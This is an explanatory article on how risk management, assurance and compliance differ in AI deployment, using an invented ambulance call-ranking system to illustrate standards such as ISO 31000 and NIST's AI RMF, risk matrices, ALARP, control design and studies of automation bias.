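# Risk management, assurance and compliance in AI deployment, and why compliance is not the same as safety

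## Three different questions about the same AI system

An organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to find out what could go wrong, check that its safeguards work, and obey the rules. Risk management means identifying and estimating risks, reducing them with controls, and deciding whether to accept what remains. Assurance means gathering, judging and communicating evidence that a claim about a system or its controls is true. Compliance means meeting the requirements of the laws, standards or contracts that apply.

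All three tasks predate AI. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the word "assurance" comes from accountancy and has since spread to cyber security and quality management. The three tasks are easy to confuse because they often share staff, documents and tests. An invented example shows the differences.

An ambulance service receives 100,000 emergency calls a year, or about 270 a day. In 2,000 of them, five or six a day, somebody's life is in danger. The service has bought an AI system from a software company. The system ranks each call by urgency, based on what the caller tells the call handler, and dispatchers send ambulances in that order. Everyone involved knows that the ranking will sometimes be wrong, so there are safeguards, including a nurse who reviews calls near the bottom of the list and can move them up.

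The risk-management question is which calls the system could rank wrongly and what would happen to those callers. For example, a man having a heart attack might complain only of nausea and an aching jaw, so the system puts him near the bottom and the ambulance comes an hour late. The assurance question is what evidence shows that the safeguards catch such calls. This can be awkward to answer, because the nurse may be on the rota every night without anybody knowing how many of these callers she spots. The compliance question is which rules apply and whether the service meets them. A compliance officer would check the service against data-protection law, equality law, health-service standards, the contract with the software company and, in an EU country, the EU AI Act.

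| | Risk management | Assurance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Knowledge of the system, the callers and past mistakes | A claim, and test results or records that bear on it | The applicable rules, and facts about the system and the service |
| What comes out | A list of risks, controls for them, and a decision on what remains | A judgement on how far the evidence supports the claim | A finding, rule by rule, of met or not met |
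| Who uses it | Managers who decide whether and how to run the system | Anyone who has to rely on the claim, inside or outside | Regulators, courts, customers and the managers who answer to them |
| What counts as failure | A serious risk that nobody noticed, or that someone accepted without good reason | Confidence in a claim that is false | A breach of a rule |

### Harm, risk and safety

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), a UK regulator, keeps a glossary for its staff called the *Risk Lexicon* because "risk", "hazard" and "harm" each have several definitions in use. People who use different definitions can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is safe.

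Harm is injury or loss to people, including loss of rights, such as losing a job to discrimination. The main international reference, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), is a guide for people who draft technical standards. Its definition of harm includes damage to property and the environment, which the definition above leaves out, but it doesn't include loss of rights. Article 1 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, does include fundamental rights, alongside health and safety. Suppose the ambulance system ranks callers with a foreign accent below other callers with the same complaint, and by luck nobody's health suffers. This is harm under a definition that includes rights, but not under the ISO/IEC one.

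A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as a life-threatening call placed near the bottom of the list. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The ISO/IEC guide and the AI Act (official wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page) define risk in almost the same words, and neither specifies how to combine the two. The ISO/IEC guide does break likelihood into three parts: how many people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the ambulance service, these are the number of callers in mortal danger, the share of them that the system ranks too low, and the chance that the nurse, or a second, more frantic call, corrects the mistake in time.

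A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a risk. The nurse's review is a control whether or not it works, so somebody has to test it. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

A system is safe when the risk that it harms people in actual use is acceptably low. Safety is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what people will accept. An ambulance service with a safe system may still, in some years, place a dying caller too far down the list. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and say that what is tolerable depends on "the current values of society". They warn that the public tends to understand "safe" as protected from all hazards, so they advise drafters to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

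The ISO/IEC guide explains the everyday adjective "safe" as meaning protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". Read literally, this lets a system count as safe even if nobody has thought of its worst hazard. A definition based on the risk in actual use avoids this problem, but nobody can observe that risk directly, so every judgment of safety is an estimate.

*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that UK ministers have interpreted the phrase "AI safety" differently again, as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI. That describes an activity, and an organisation can do a great deal of it while the risk stays too high.

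### Terms from law and from practice

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name; a deployer uses a system professionally. In the example, the software company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer. A high-risk AI system under the Act is one that has a listed use or is part of a regulated product, and that must meet the strictest requirements short of a ban. For the listed uses, those requirements apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. "High-risk" is therefore a legal category, not an estimate of how dangerous a particular system is.

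Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or system meets specified requirements. Providers can simplify this by following a harmonised standard, which is a type of European technical standard. Once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, following it gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The presumption does not establish that those requirements were the right ones for a given ambulance service.

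Some terms come from practice rather than the Act. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The three lines model divides work among those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks and compliance, and internal audit. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks containing their own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models.

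### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

Assurance is the hardest of the three functions to define, because people use the word for different kinds of work. In April 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body that advised on data and AI, addressed this in three blog posts. The first, *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), pointed out that people were using "audit" for two activities that have little in common. Accountants developed one to check financial statements for fraud and error, and tax and data-protection authorities have since adopted it. The other, the bias audit, comes from social science. In the classic experiment, researchers send out two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and the other under a South Asian-sounding name, and compare the replies.

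The last post in the series, CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), drew from this a general distinction between compliance assurance, which checks a system against existing standards, and risk assurance, which is an open-ended inquiry into how the system works and what harm it might do. In the CDEI's classification, compliance assurance includes financial-style audits, certification, the accreditation of testers and certifiers, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated requirement. Risk assurance includes bias audits, assessments of a system's likely impact before launch and its actual impact afterwards, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail.

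At the ambulance service, compliance assurance might involve an outside auditor checking the system against a standard that requires it to rank every call within a set number of seconds. The auditor times a sample of calls and reports a pass or a fail. Risk assurance might involve two paramedics and a call handler spending a week trying to find callers the system misreads, such as a woman whispering because an intruder is in the house, a child who doesn't know the word for what is wrong with her father, or a man who sounds drunk and is having a stroke. Their exercise has no pass or fail result, and there is no standard that would show whether they had done it badly.

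In the CDEI's account, a fixed standard gives consistent results that outsiders can compare, but it handles the particulars of a single setting poorly. An open inquiry can deal with those particulars, but it depends on the judgement of whoever conducts it, who may have different concerns from the people the system affects. The CDEI held that independent third parties are essential to compliance assurance but not to risk assurance. The claim about risk assurance is open to doubt, because the staff who chose the system know the most about its setting but also have the least reason to look hard for its faults.

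The CDEI saw some people using impact assessments to settle questions of compliance, which made the assessments long and burdensome. Others talked about audits as if passing one could settle open questions about a system's effects. The CDEI proposed using compliance assurance for basic quality and safety issues that recur in many settings, and leaving issues specific to one organisation to its own assessments.

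In practice, the boundary between an open inquiry and a compliance check moves. A bias audit is an open inquiry until a legislator or buyer sets the figure a system must reach, after which the same calculation is a compliance check. In 2021, few such standards had been set for AI, and the CDEI named the lack of commonly accepted standards as the main barrier to compliance assurance.

### How the UK government now defines assurance

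The government's later definitions cover both kinds. In 2023 the CDEI, as Computer Weekly quoted it, described assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system "meets relevant criteria", which could be regulations, industry standards or ethical guidelines. In February 2024 the government applied the same three steps to the trustworthiness of AI systems. The government explains that measuring means gathering data on how a system functions; evaluating means assessing its risks and impacts, perhaps against agreed benchmarks; and communicating means giving the findings to those who need them, in a report, on a dashboard or eventually through a certificate. For the nurse's review, that would mean counting the misranked calls she catches and misses, judging whether she catches enough, and reporting the results to the service's board and perhaps the public.

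The wording of the definition has kept changing. In November 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote of tools to "measure, evaluate, communicate and mitigate" the risks of AI. Adding "mitigate" brings assurance close to risk management, because mitigating a risk means applying a control. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) dropped that verb and returned to defining assurance in terms of trustworthiness. In June 2026 DSIT convened a group of professional and standards bodies, led by the chartered institute BCS, to lay the groundwork for an assurance profession. BCS's announcement, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI and grow UK assurance market* (2026), contains the newest definition, which keeps the other three verbs but applies them to the broader question of whether a system is "trustworthy, safe, secure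 and working as intended".

That is an improvement on trustworthiness alone, which nobody can test without first breaking it down into particular claims. But it is still very broad. The UK government's 2024 list of assurance techniques includes risk assessment, compliance audit and conformity assessment. By contrast, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, holds that assurance is distinct from compliance because it evaluates more broadly and deeply whether a system is reliable and safe. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade body techUK, calls assurance "not a compliance checkbox", though some of techUK's members sell assurance and have an interest in its being more than that.

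Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks which claim the evidence is meant to support. "The nurse catches nine out of ten misranked calls" is a claim about a control, and evidence for it helps managers decide whether to accept the residual risk. "The service meets its duties under equality law" is a claim about compliance. Assurance can support either claim, but evidence for one may be useless for the other. Either way, somebody has to produce the evidence. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a model for public bodies from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), gives the lowest of four marks to a team that offers only the sentence "We have tested this".

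### How the answers can come apart

A good answer to one of the three questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A UK government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), lists safety and compliance as separate qualities, with worst-case scenarios as the test for safety and a check against laws and policies as the test for compliance. Failure to meet legal requirements is only one of the nine categories of risk in the CDDO model.

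An organisation can test a system well against the wrong requirement. The CDDO expects AI systems in the most critical tier of its model, which covers decisions with safety consequences, to give correct outputs at least 95% of the time on a test set. Suppose the ambulance service tests only whether its system correctly judges calls as life-threatening or not, using a year's 100,000 calls, of which 2,000 are life-threatening. A system that never judged a call life-threatening would score 98% and pass, but miss all 2,000 people in mortal danger. The CDDO notes that "high accuracy" is not a control, and also asks for other measures and an independent test campaign. A service that adopted only the 95% threshold would have sound evidence for a claim that was no use to it. Even when the requirement is right, the test result may not apply where the system will be used. Crick (2026), in *Have your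 say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, points out that a test may show how a system performed on a given dataset, but prospective users still have to work out how far the result applies to their own data, workflow and staff. For example, good results on calls from a city with a young population may not hold in a rural district with many pensioners.

A service can also be compliant when nobody has asked what could go wrong. It may have its privacy paperwork in order, a valid contract and a system that ranks every call within the permitted time, but never have considered the man whose stroke makes him sound drunk. Some rules require a risk assessment, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because confirming that an assessment exists doesn't show whether it is any good. A breach doesn't always mean danger, either. A service could run an excellent system and be out of compliance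 because it filed one accurate report a week late, without having put any caller at risk.

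## Identifying risks and deciding which to accept

An ambulance service needs a routine for identifying hazards, such as a stroke that makes a caller sound drunk, before they come up in a real call. Risk managers in most industries follow much the same routine. They set the context, find hazards, estimate the risk from each, compare it with a criterion, treat the risks that are too high, accept or reject what remains, and start again.

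The standard description of this cycle is *Risk management* (2018), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes as ISO 31000 for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO/IEC (2023) extended it to AI in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, which keeps the same clauses and adds advice on AI where needed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead divides the work into four functions in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Govern covers policies, roles and culture. Map covers what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. The framework's chapter on these functions, *AI RMF Core*, says the actions under them are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence, so the functions match the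 steps of the cycle only roughly.

| Step | ISO 31000 term | NIST function | At the ambulance service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the context | Scope, context and criteria | Govern, Map | Decide which calls the system will rank, and how many misranked calls would be too many |
| Find hazards | Risk identification | Map | List the ways a life-threatening call could end up low on the list |
| Estimate | Risk analysis | Map, Measure | Work out how often that happens and how badly callers suffer |
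| Compare | Risk evaluation | Measure, Manage | Set the estimate against the limit |
| Treat | Risk treatment | Manage | Change the system or the work around it |
| Accept or reject | Risk treatment | Manage | Sign off what remains, or stop using the system |
| Repeat | Monitoring and review | Govern, Measure, Manage | Go back over the list after an update, an accident or a change in the callers |

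All three documents are voluntary, although the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to run a similar cycle. Organizations cannot be certified to ISO 31000, according to ISO. Two of the three documents are being revised, though the 2018 version of ISO 31000 and the 2023 version of NIST's framework remain current for now. A committee draft of the next ISO 31000 went to ballot at ISO in January 2026. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework.

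### Context and criteria

Setting the context means writing down what the system is for, who will use it, whom it can affect and what everyone is assuming. The ambulance service might be assuming that callers speak the local language, or that call handlers type what they hear. The service also depends on the software company for much of what it knows about the system. NIST notes that developers often don't know how a customer will use their system, and that developer and customer may measure risk differently. For example, the company may report only overall accuracy, which can hide missed emergencies. ISO/IEC also advise talking to people outside the organisation, because an AI system can affect groups that had no stake in how things were done before.

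In the ISO sequence, an organisation defines its criteria before it assesses any risk. This order helps keep the criteria from being adjusted to fit the results. If a board has already paid for the system when it learns that 60 people a year in mortal danger will be placed too far down the list, it is likely to decide that 60 is acceptable. NIST places a first go/no-go decision at the end of mapping, when rejecting the system still costs fairly little.

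### Two ways of finding hazards

The annexes of ISO/IEC 23894 list common sources of AI risk, which helps people remember them. Engineers also have methods that force them to look for risks where they otherwise wouldn't.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which originated in the US military in the 1940s, starts from the parts of a system. For each part, analysts ask how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. Many then score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. At the ambulance service, the parts include the form the call handler fills in, the link that carries it to the ranking model, the model itself and the dispatcher's screen. Examining each part can help analysts find failures that people worried about the AI could easily miss. For example, if the screen froze,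 the dispatcher could be working from a list ten minutes old, with no sign of trouble, and a child who stopped breathing five minutes ago would not be on it.

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts start by naming the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe and work out how that could happen. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, because taking it causes harm, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long.

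Ranking an emergency call by urgency can go wrong in at least four ways. The system could fail to rank a dying caller at all. It could rank so many minor complaints as urgent that no ambulance is left for her. It could rank her correctly, but a minute after the last free ambulance has gone. It could also stop reassessing a caller too soon. For example, a woman rings with stomach pain and gets a middling rank, which is right at the time. Twenty minutes later she collapses from internal bleeding, but nobody has rung her back, so her rank never changes.

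In that last case, the form, the link, the model and the screen all worked as designed, so an FMEA of those parts would have no failure to list. STPA, in turn, could miss the frozen screen if the diagram showed only that the dispatcher sees the list. Leveson and John Thomas say in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. But *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), by Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues, applied both to a car's collision-avoidance system and found largely the same types of hazard, with more component failures from FMEA and more software errors from STPA.

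Both methods would produce the entry "ranks a life-threatening call too low", but neither supplies medical knowledge, so a paramedic would have to add that someone having a stroke can sound drunk.

### Expected harm

With a list in hand, the service needs to know which hazards matter most. The usual measure is expected harm, which adds up the probability of each possible outcome times its severity:

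expected harm = (probability₁ × severity₁) + (probability₂ × severity₂) + …

Suppose tests suggest that the system ranks 3% of life-threatening calls too low. With 2,000 such calls a year, that is 60 misranked calls. Each is a hazardous event, but some of the callers will be unharmed by the wait. Suppose that, without any safeguard, the delay would kill one in ten of these callers and leave three in ten with a lasting injury. For each life-threatening call, the probability of a death from misranking is then 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, and the probability of a lasting injury is 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009. Over 2,000 calls, that comes to 6 deaths and 18 lasting injuries a year.

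Adding these deaths and lasting injuries together requires a common unit, and no test can determine how many injuries should count as much as one death. The total is equivalent to 12 deaths if three injuries do, and 15 if two do.

The total also depends on how accurate the 3% estimate is. If it comes from a test in which the system misranked six of 200 calls, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.1% and 6.4%, or 22 to 128 callers a year.

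Whether 60 is a lot depends on what would happen without the system. NIST notes that a system meant to assist or replace human judgement needs a human baseline, which is hard to construct because people and machines do the task differently. Suppose call handlers working alone would misrank 4%, or 80 callers. The system then misranks 20 fewer people a year, but its 60 may not all be among the handlers' 80. The handlers might have recognised a stroke that the system missed, and missed a heart attack that it caught. A total can also hide who bears the harm. If most of the 60 were callers speaking through an interpreter, expected harm would be the same, but the service would have a serious discrimination problem.

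### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip this arithmetic and use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a score or a colour. Staff place every hazard in a cell and deal with those in red cells first.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a grid can put risks in the wrong order because it treats everything inside one band as equal. Suppose the service multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score. It scores likelihood as 1 if an event has less than a 10% chance of happening in a year and 2 if the chance is between 10% and 50%. It scores severity as 2 for any event that would seriously harm between 10 and 100 people.

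| Risk | Chance in a year | People seriously harmed | Matrix score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update garbles calls from one district | 11% | 11 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1.2 people a year |
| The system fails during a heatwave | 9% | 95 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 8.6 people a year |

The matrix ranks the faulty update first, although the heatwave failure has seven times the expected harm. Cox found that the problem is worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent events are mild and rare ones severe. Many real hazards follow this pattern. For such risks, he argued, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better decisions.

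Risk matrices can be defended on practical grounds without disputing Cox's mathematics. Busy organisations that don't use a matrix seldom do a careful calculation instead. With a matrix, a paramedic, a programmer and a finance director can place the same hazard on the same grid and argue about why they disagree. It usually separates trivial risks from grave ones, even if it ranks those in between poorly. Cox himself offered design rules that prevent the worst errors. One is that no cell in the lowest band of likelihood or severity should be red, though the drawback is that a very unlikely catastrophe then can't be shown as red. A matrix seems reasonable for a first sort, but when two risks compete for the same money and somebody has figures for both, they can be compared quickly by multiplying likelihood by severity.

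### Deciding what to accept

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation is willing to take to achieve its aims. NIST uses the related term risk tolerance but does not prescribe a level. The level has to come from laws, industry norms and the organisation's own priorities, and NIST expects senior executives to take responsibility for the decision. Appetite statements are often too vague to use. For example, a manager cannot use "We have a low appetite for patient harm" to decide whether 60 misranked calls are acceptable.

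A numerical threshold can help an organisation decide which risks to accept. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published some in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a member of the public, HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers now write their own thresholds.

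People can still disagree about a risk expressed as a number, because someone has to choose the denominator. Suppose the ambulance service covers a million people. Six deaths a year is a risk of 6 in a million per resident, far below HSE's upper limit. If the service counts only the 2,000 people who call with a life-threatening emergency, the same six deaths are a risk of 3 in 1,000, thirty times the limit. The second figure is closer to what someone having a heart attack would want to know, though neither comparison is official, because HSE drew up its figures for industrial hazards.

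HSE expects organisations to reduce risks between its two limits to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and it favours safety, because an organisation must adopt a measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose the service values preventing a death at £2 million, and ringing waiting callers back every fifteen minutes would cost £400,000 a year and prevent two deaths. The measure is worth £4 million, ten times its cost, so the service has to adopt it. Spending £30 million a year on a second ranking system to prevent one more death would be grossly disproportionate. A measure that costs £3 million and prevents one death is harder to judge, because the cost exceeds the benefit but perhaps not grossly, and there is no fixed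 ratio for deciding. ALARP also applies only to measures that someone has proposed, so the service would not assess the callbacks until someone thought of them.

NIST lists four possible responses to a risk that is too high: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. An ambulance service could improve its AI system, make the software company liable for errors, exclude calls about children, or accept the risk as it stands. NIST also asks organisations to consider alternatives that don't use AI. If severe harm is already occurring or significant harm is imminent, NIST says deployment should stop "in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. Switching off the ambulance service's system on a Saturday night, with staff who have never worked without it, could harm more callers than leaving it on.

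### Risk to the organisation and risk to the callers

Transferring a risk to another organisation can shift the financial loss without protecting the people who could be harmed. If a software company accepts liability for the system that ranks an ambulance service's emergency calls, a misranked call costs the service less money, but the caller waits just as long.

Standards differ in how they define risk. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good or bad. In practice, the objectives tend to be the organisation's. NIST counts harm to individuals, groups and society as well as to organisations. In a note to ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC acknowledge that some standards define risk as any deviation from objectives, while others, especially those on safety, define it as bad outcomes only.

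A risk register is the list in which an organisation records each risk with its score, owner and treatment. Large organisations combine their departments' registers into one profile so that executives can compare, say, a software fault with a strike. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes how to do this for technology risks. According to NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), organisations can then express such risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms". An ambulance service's mission is to save its callers, so harm to them should count as a mission risk, but it can still be left out if the register converts everything into money.

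Suppose the ambulance service scores each risk by its expected yearly cost to the service. One risk is a late annual return to the regulator, with a 20% chance of a £500,000 penalty. Another is that the system mistakes strokes for drunkenness, which leaves ten people a year dead or disabled. Families seldom learn why the ambulance was late, so only one in a hundred brings a claim, which wins £500,000.

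| Risk | Calculation | Cost to the service | People dead or disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late annual return | 0.2 × £500,000 | £100,000 a year | None |
| Strokes mistaken for drunkenness | 10 × 0.01 × £500,000 | £50,000 a year | 10 a year |

The late return scores twice as high as the strokes in the register. Worse, the service could lower the score for the strokes by making its records harder for families to obtain.

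Organisations have good reasons to track risks to themselves. An ambulance service that goes bankrupt cannot answer calls, and the prospect of fines and lawsuits gives its board a reason to care about callers. But that incentive works only to the extent that somebody detects the harm and traces it back to the service. Scoring harm to people in a separate column of the risk register, with its own limit, at least prevents low legal costs from offsetting harm that would ruin ten people's lives.

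### Hazards nobody listed and probabilities nobody can estimate

Every method so far works only on hazards that somebody has thought of. To find more of them, NIST suggests using public incident reports, experience with similar systems and feedback from people outside the team. An organisation will still miss some, so NIST also asks for procedures to respond to previously unknown risks, and for named people responsible for switching the system off. This preparation can help even when nobody predicted the hazard. Dispatchers who have practised working without the ranking are better prepared to lose it, whether the cause is a cyberattack, a bad update or something no one had imagined.

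Other hazards on the list have no numerical estimate. NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean it is high or low, and organisations using its framework should document the risks they can't measure. Unmeasured risks are easy to mistake for low ones in a spreadsheet, because a blank cell counts as zero in the total.

Managers can decide without estimating an event's probability by working out how likely it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose nobody can say how likely the system is to break down during a major disaster, but the service thinks that dispatchers who had rehearsed for it would save 20 lives, worth £40 million at £2 million each. If the rehearsals cost £40,000 a year, they are worth holding as long as the yearly chance of such a breakdown is above 1 in 1,000. Managers who can't agree whether the chance is 1% or 10% can still agree to hold the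 rehearsals. If their guesses fall on both sides of the break-even point, the method doesn't help, and the board has to choose how cautious to be. It should record this as a choice so that nobody later mistakes it for a measurement.

Risk estimates also go out of date. ISO/IEC consider repeated assessment particularly important for AI because some systems keep learning in use, and because customers' expectations and the law keep changing. The ambulance service has reason to go back to its list when the software company issues an update, when a new retirement village opens in the district, or when a paramedic reports that the person on the bench by the station who seemed drunk was having a stroke.

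## Building controls and watching them in use

Once the ambulance service decides that it can't accept 60 wrongly ranked emergencies a year, it needs a control to reduce that number. Risk registers often describe such a control with a phrase like "clinical oversight of low-ranked calls". On a busy night, everyone on shift can assume that somebody else is doing the oversight.

A usable control has an objective, an owner, a trigger, a required action, a measure of success and a record. For the nurse's review, the service might write this:

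| Part | The nurse's review |
|---|---|
| Objective | No caller in mortal danger stays in the bottom half of the list for more than ten minutes |
| Owner | The head of clinical services, who also sets the nurses' rota |
| Trigger | The system places a call in the bottom half |
| Required action | Within ten minutes, the nurse reads the notes, rings the caller back if anything is unclear, and either confirms the rank or moves the call up |
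| Measure of success | The share of wrongly ranked life-threatening calls that she moves up in time |
| Record | The time, her decision and her reason, for every call she reviews |

Writing the control out in full reveals problems that were hard to see in the phrase. Reviewing half of 270 calls a day at four minutes each takes nine hours. One nurse per shift can manage that on an ordinary day, but not in the hour after midnight on New Year's Eve, when 40 calls might come in and the 20 reviews would take her 80 minutes. The control's owner therefore has to be someone who can put a second nurse on the rota. Counting completed reviews would be an easier measure, but a nurse who confirmed every rank without reading the calls would score 100%. If she recorded only the calls whose rank she changed, nobody could later tell which of the others she had reviewed and which she had never opened.

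Lists of possible controls are easy to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* offers 39, 22 technical and 17 on policy. Such a list is useful for ideas, but an entry like "fail-safe mechanisms" still needs all six parts before anyone can implement it.

### Preventing, detecting and correcting

Preventive controls stop a hazardous event from happening, detective controls reveal one that has happened, and corrective controls limit the damage. Several of the examples below are specific to AI, and one involves an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software.

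| Control | Kind | At the ambulance service |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting use | Preventive | Call handlers rank calls about babies themselves |
| Input filter | Preventive | The software sends back any form with no entry for breathing |
| Output filter | Preventive | A fixed rule puts every patient who isn't breathing at the top, whatever the model's ranking |
| Limits on an agent | Preventive | An agent that tidies call records has no permission to close a call |
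| Human review | Detective, then corrective | The nurse spots a misranked call and moves it up |
| Logging | Detective | The software stores each ranking with the notes and the model's version number |
| Rollback | Corrective | The service returns to last week's model after a bad update |

A service needs controls to prevent problems, detect them and respond to them. If it has only preventive controls, its operators won't know when those fail, and an alarm is no use unless someone is responsible for answering it.

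Removing a hazard usually works better than warning people about it. For example, a frozen screen can leave a dispatcher working from a list ten minutes old. The service could put up a notice telling dispatchers to check the clock in the corner of the screen, but that works only if they all remember to look every time, even at the end of a twelve-hour shift. If the software instead blanked the list whenever it was more than 30 seconds old, nobody could work from a stale one. Under ISO/IEC's guide to safety, designers should likewise first try to make the product inherently safe, then add guards, and rely on warnings for whatever risk is left.

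But removal can bring back an older hazard. A blank screen leaves the dispatcher without a list, so she needs a fallback. Excluding calls about babies from the system prevents its mistakes on those calls, but call handlers misrank more life-threatening calls overall than the system does. The restriction makes sense only if handlers rank calls about babies better than they rank calls in general.

### Layers of controls

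A dispatcher usually sees each call before the nurse reaches it and can overrule the ranking. If the dispatcher catches 80% of the 60 wrongly ranked calls a year, 60 × 0.2 = 12 remain. Expected deaths then fall from 6 a year to 1.2, and lasting injuries from 18 to 3.6.

But the 80% may date from the system's first weeks, when she didn't trust it. After a year of mostly sensible rankings, she may rely on them more. If her catch rate falls to 50%, 30 calls get past her, with 3 deaths and 9 lasting injuries. The software hasn't changed, and the risk register still lists 12 missed calls.

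If the nurse is added and also catches 80%, the two failure rates can be multiplied only if the checks are independent, meaning that she is as likely to catch a call the dispatcher missed as any other. In that case, 60 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.4 calls a year would get past both. But both women read the same notes. Suppose that in 48 of the 60 calls the notes contain plain signs of an emergency, and in the other 12 the call handler has typed "drunk, abusive". If both women catch all of the 48 and none of the 12, each still catches 80%, but together they miss 12 calls, five times the 2.4 calculated above.

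Real emergency calls give some reason to expect this. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies of AI in ambulance dispatch. One study examined the errors of a system that monitors live calls for cardiac arrest. The arrests it missed commonly involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. A human listener would probably struggle with the same calls. A second layer therefore adds most when it draws on different information. The nurse could listen to the recording instead of reading the notes, or ring the caller back.

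### How people treat AI advice

Researchers have measured deference to AI advice in several experiments, many of them on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave an average score of 84.9% to those with sound advice and 73.3% to those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference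 was 14 percentage points.

Deference may not explain all of that difference, because the comparison group had correct recommendations, which presumably helped. No group worked without AI, so the trial shows how much worse doctors do with bad advice than with good advice, but not how much worse they do than on their own.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, put the frequency of automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7%. This measure is stricter because it concerns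 errors that people would have been unlikely to make without the AI. Time pressure didn't make such errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe.

None of these figures gives the dispatcher's catch rate, and her task is harder in one respect because she sees errors far less often. The doctors in the Pakistani trial saw errors in half of the altered recommendations, while the dispatchers' 60 dangerous errors are spread over 100,000 calls, or about one in 1,700. A dispatcher may see a thousand sound rankings in a row, which gives her good reason to trust the next one even if it is wrong.

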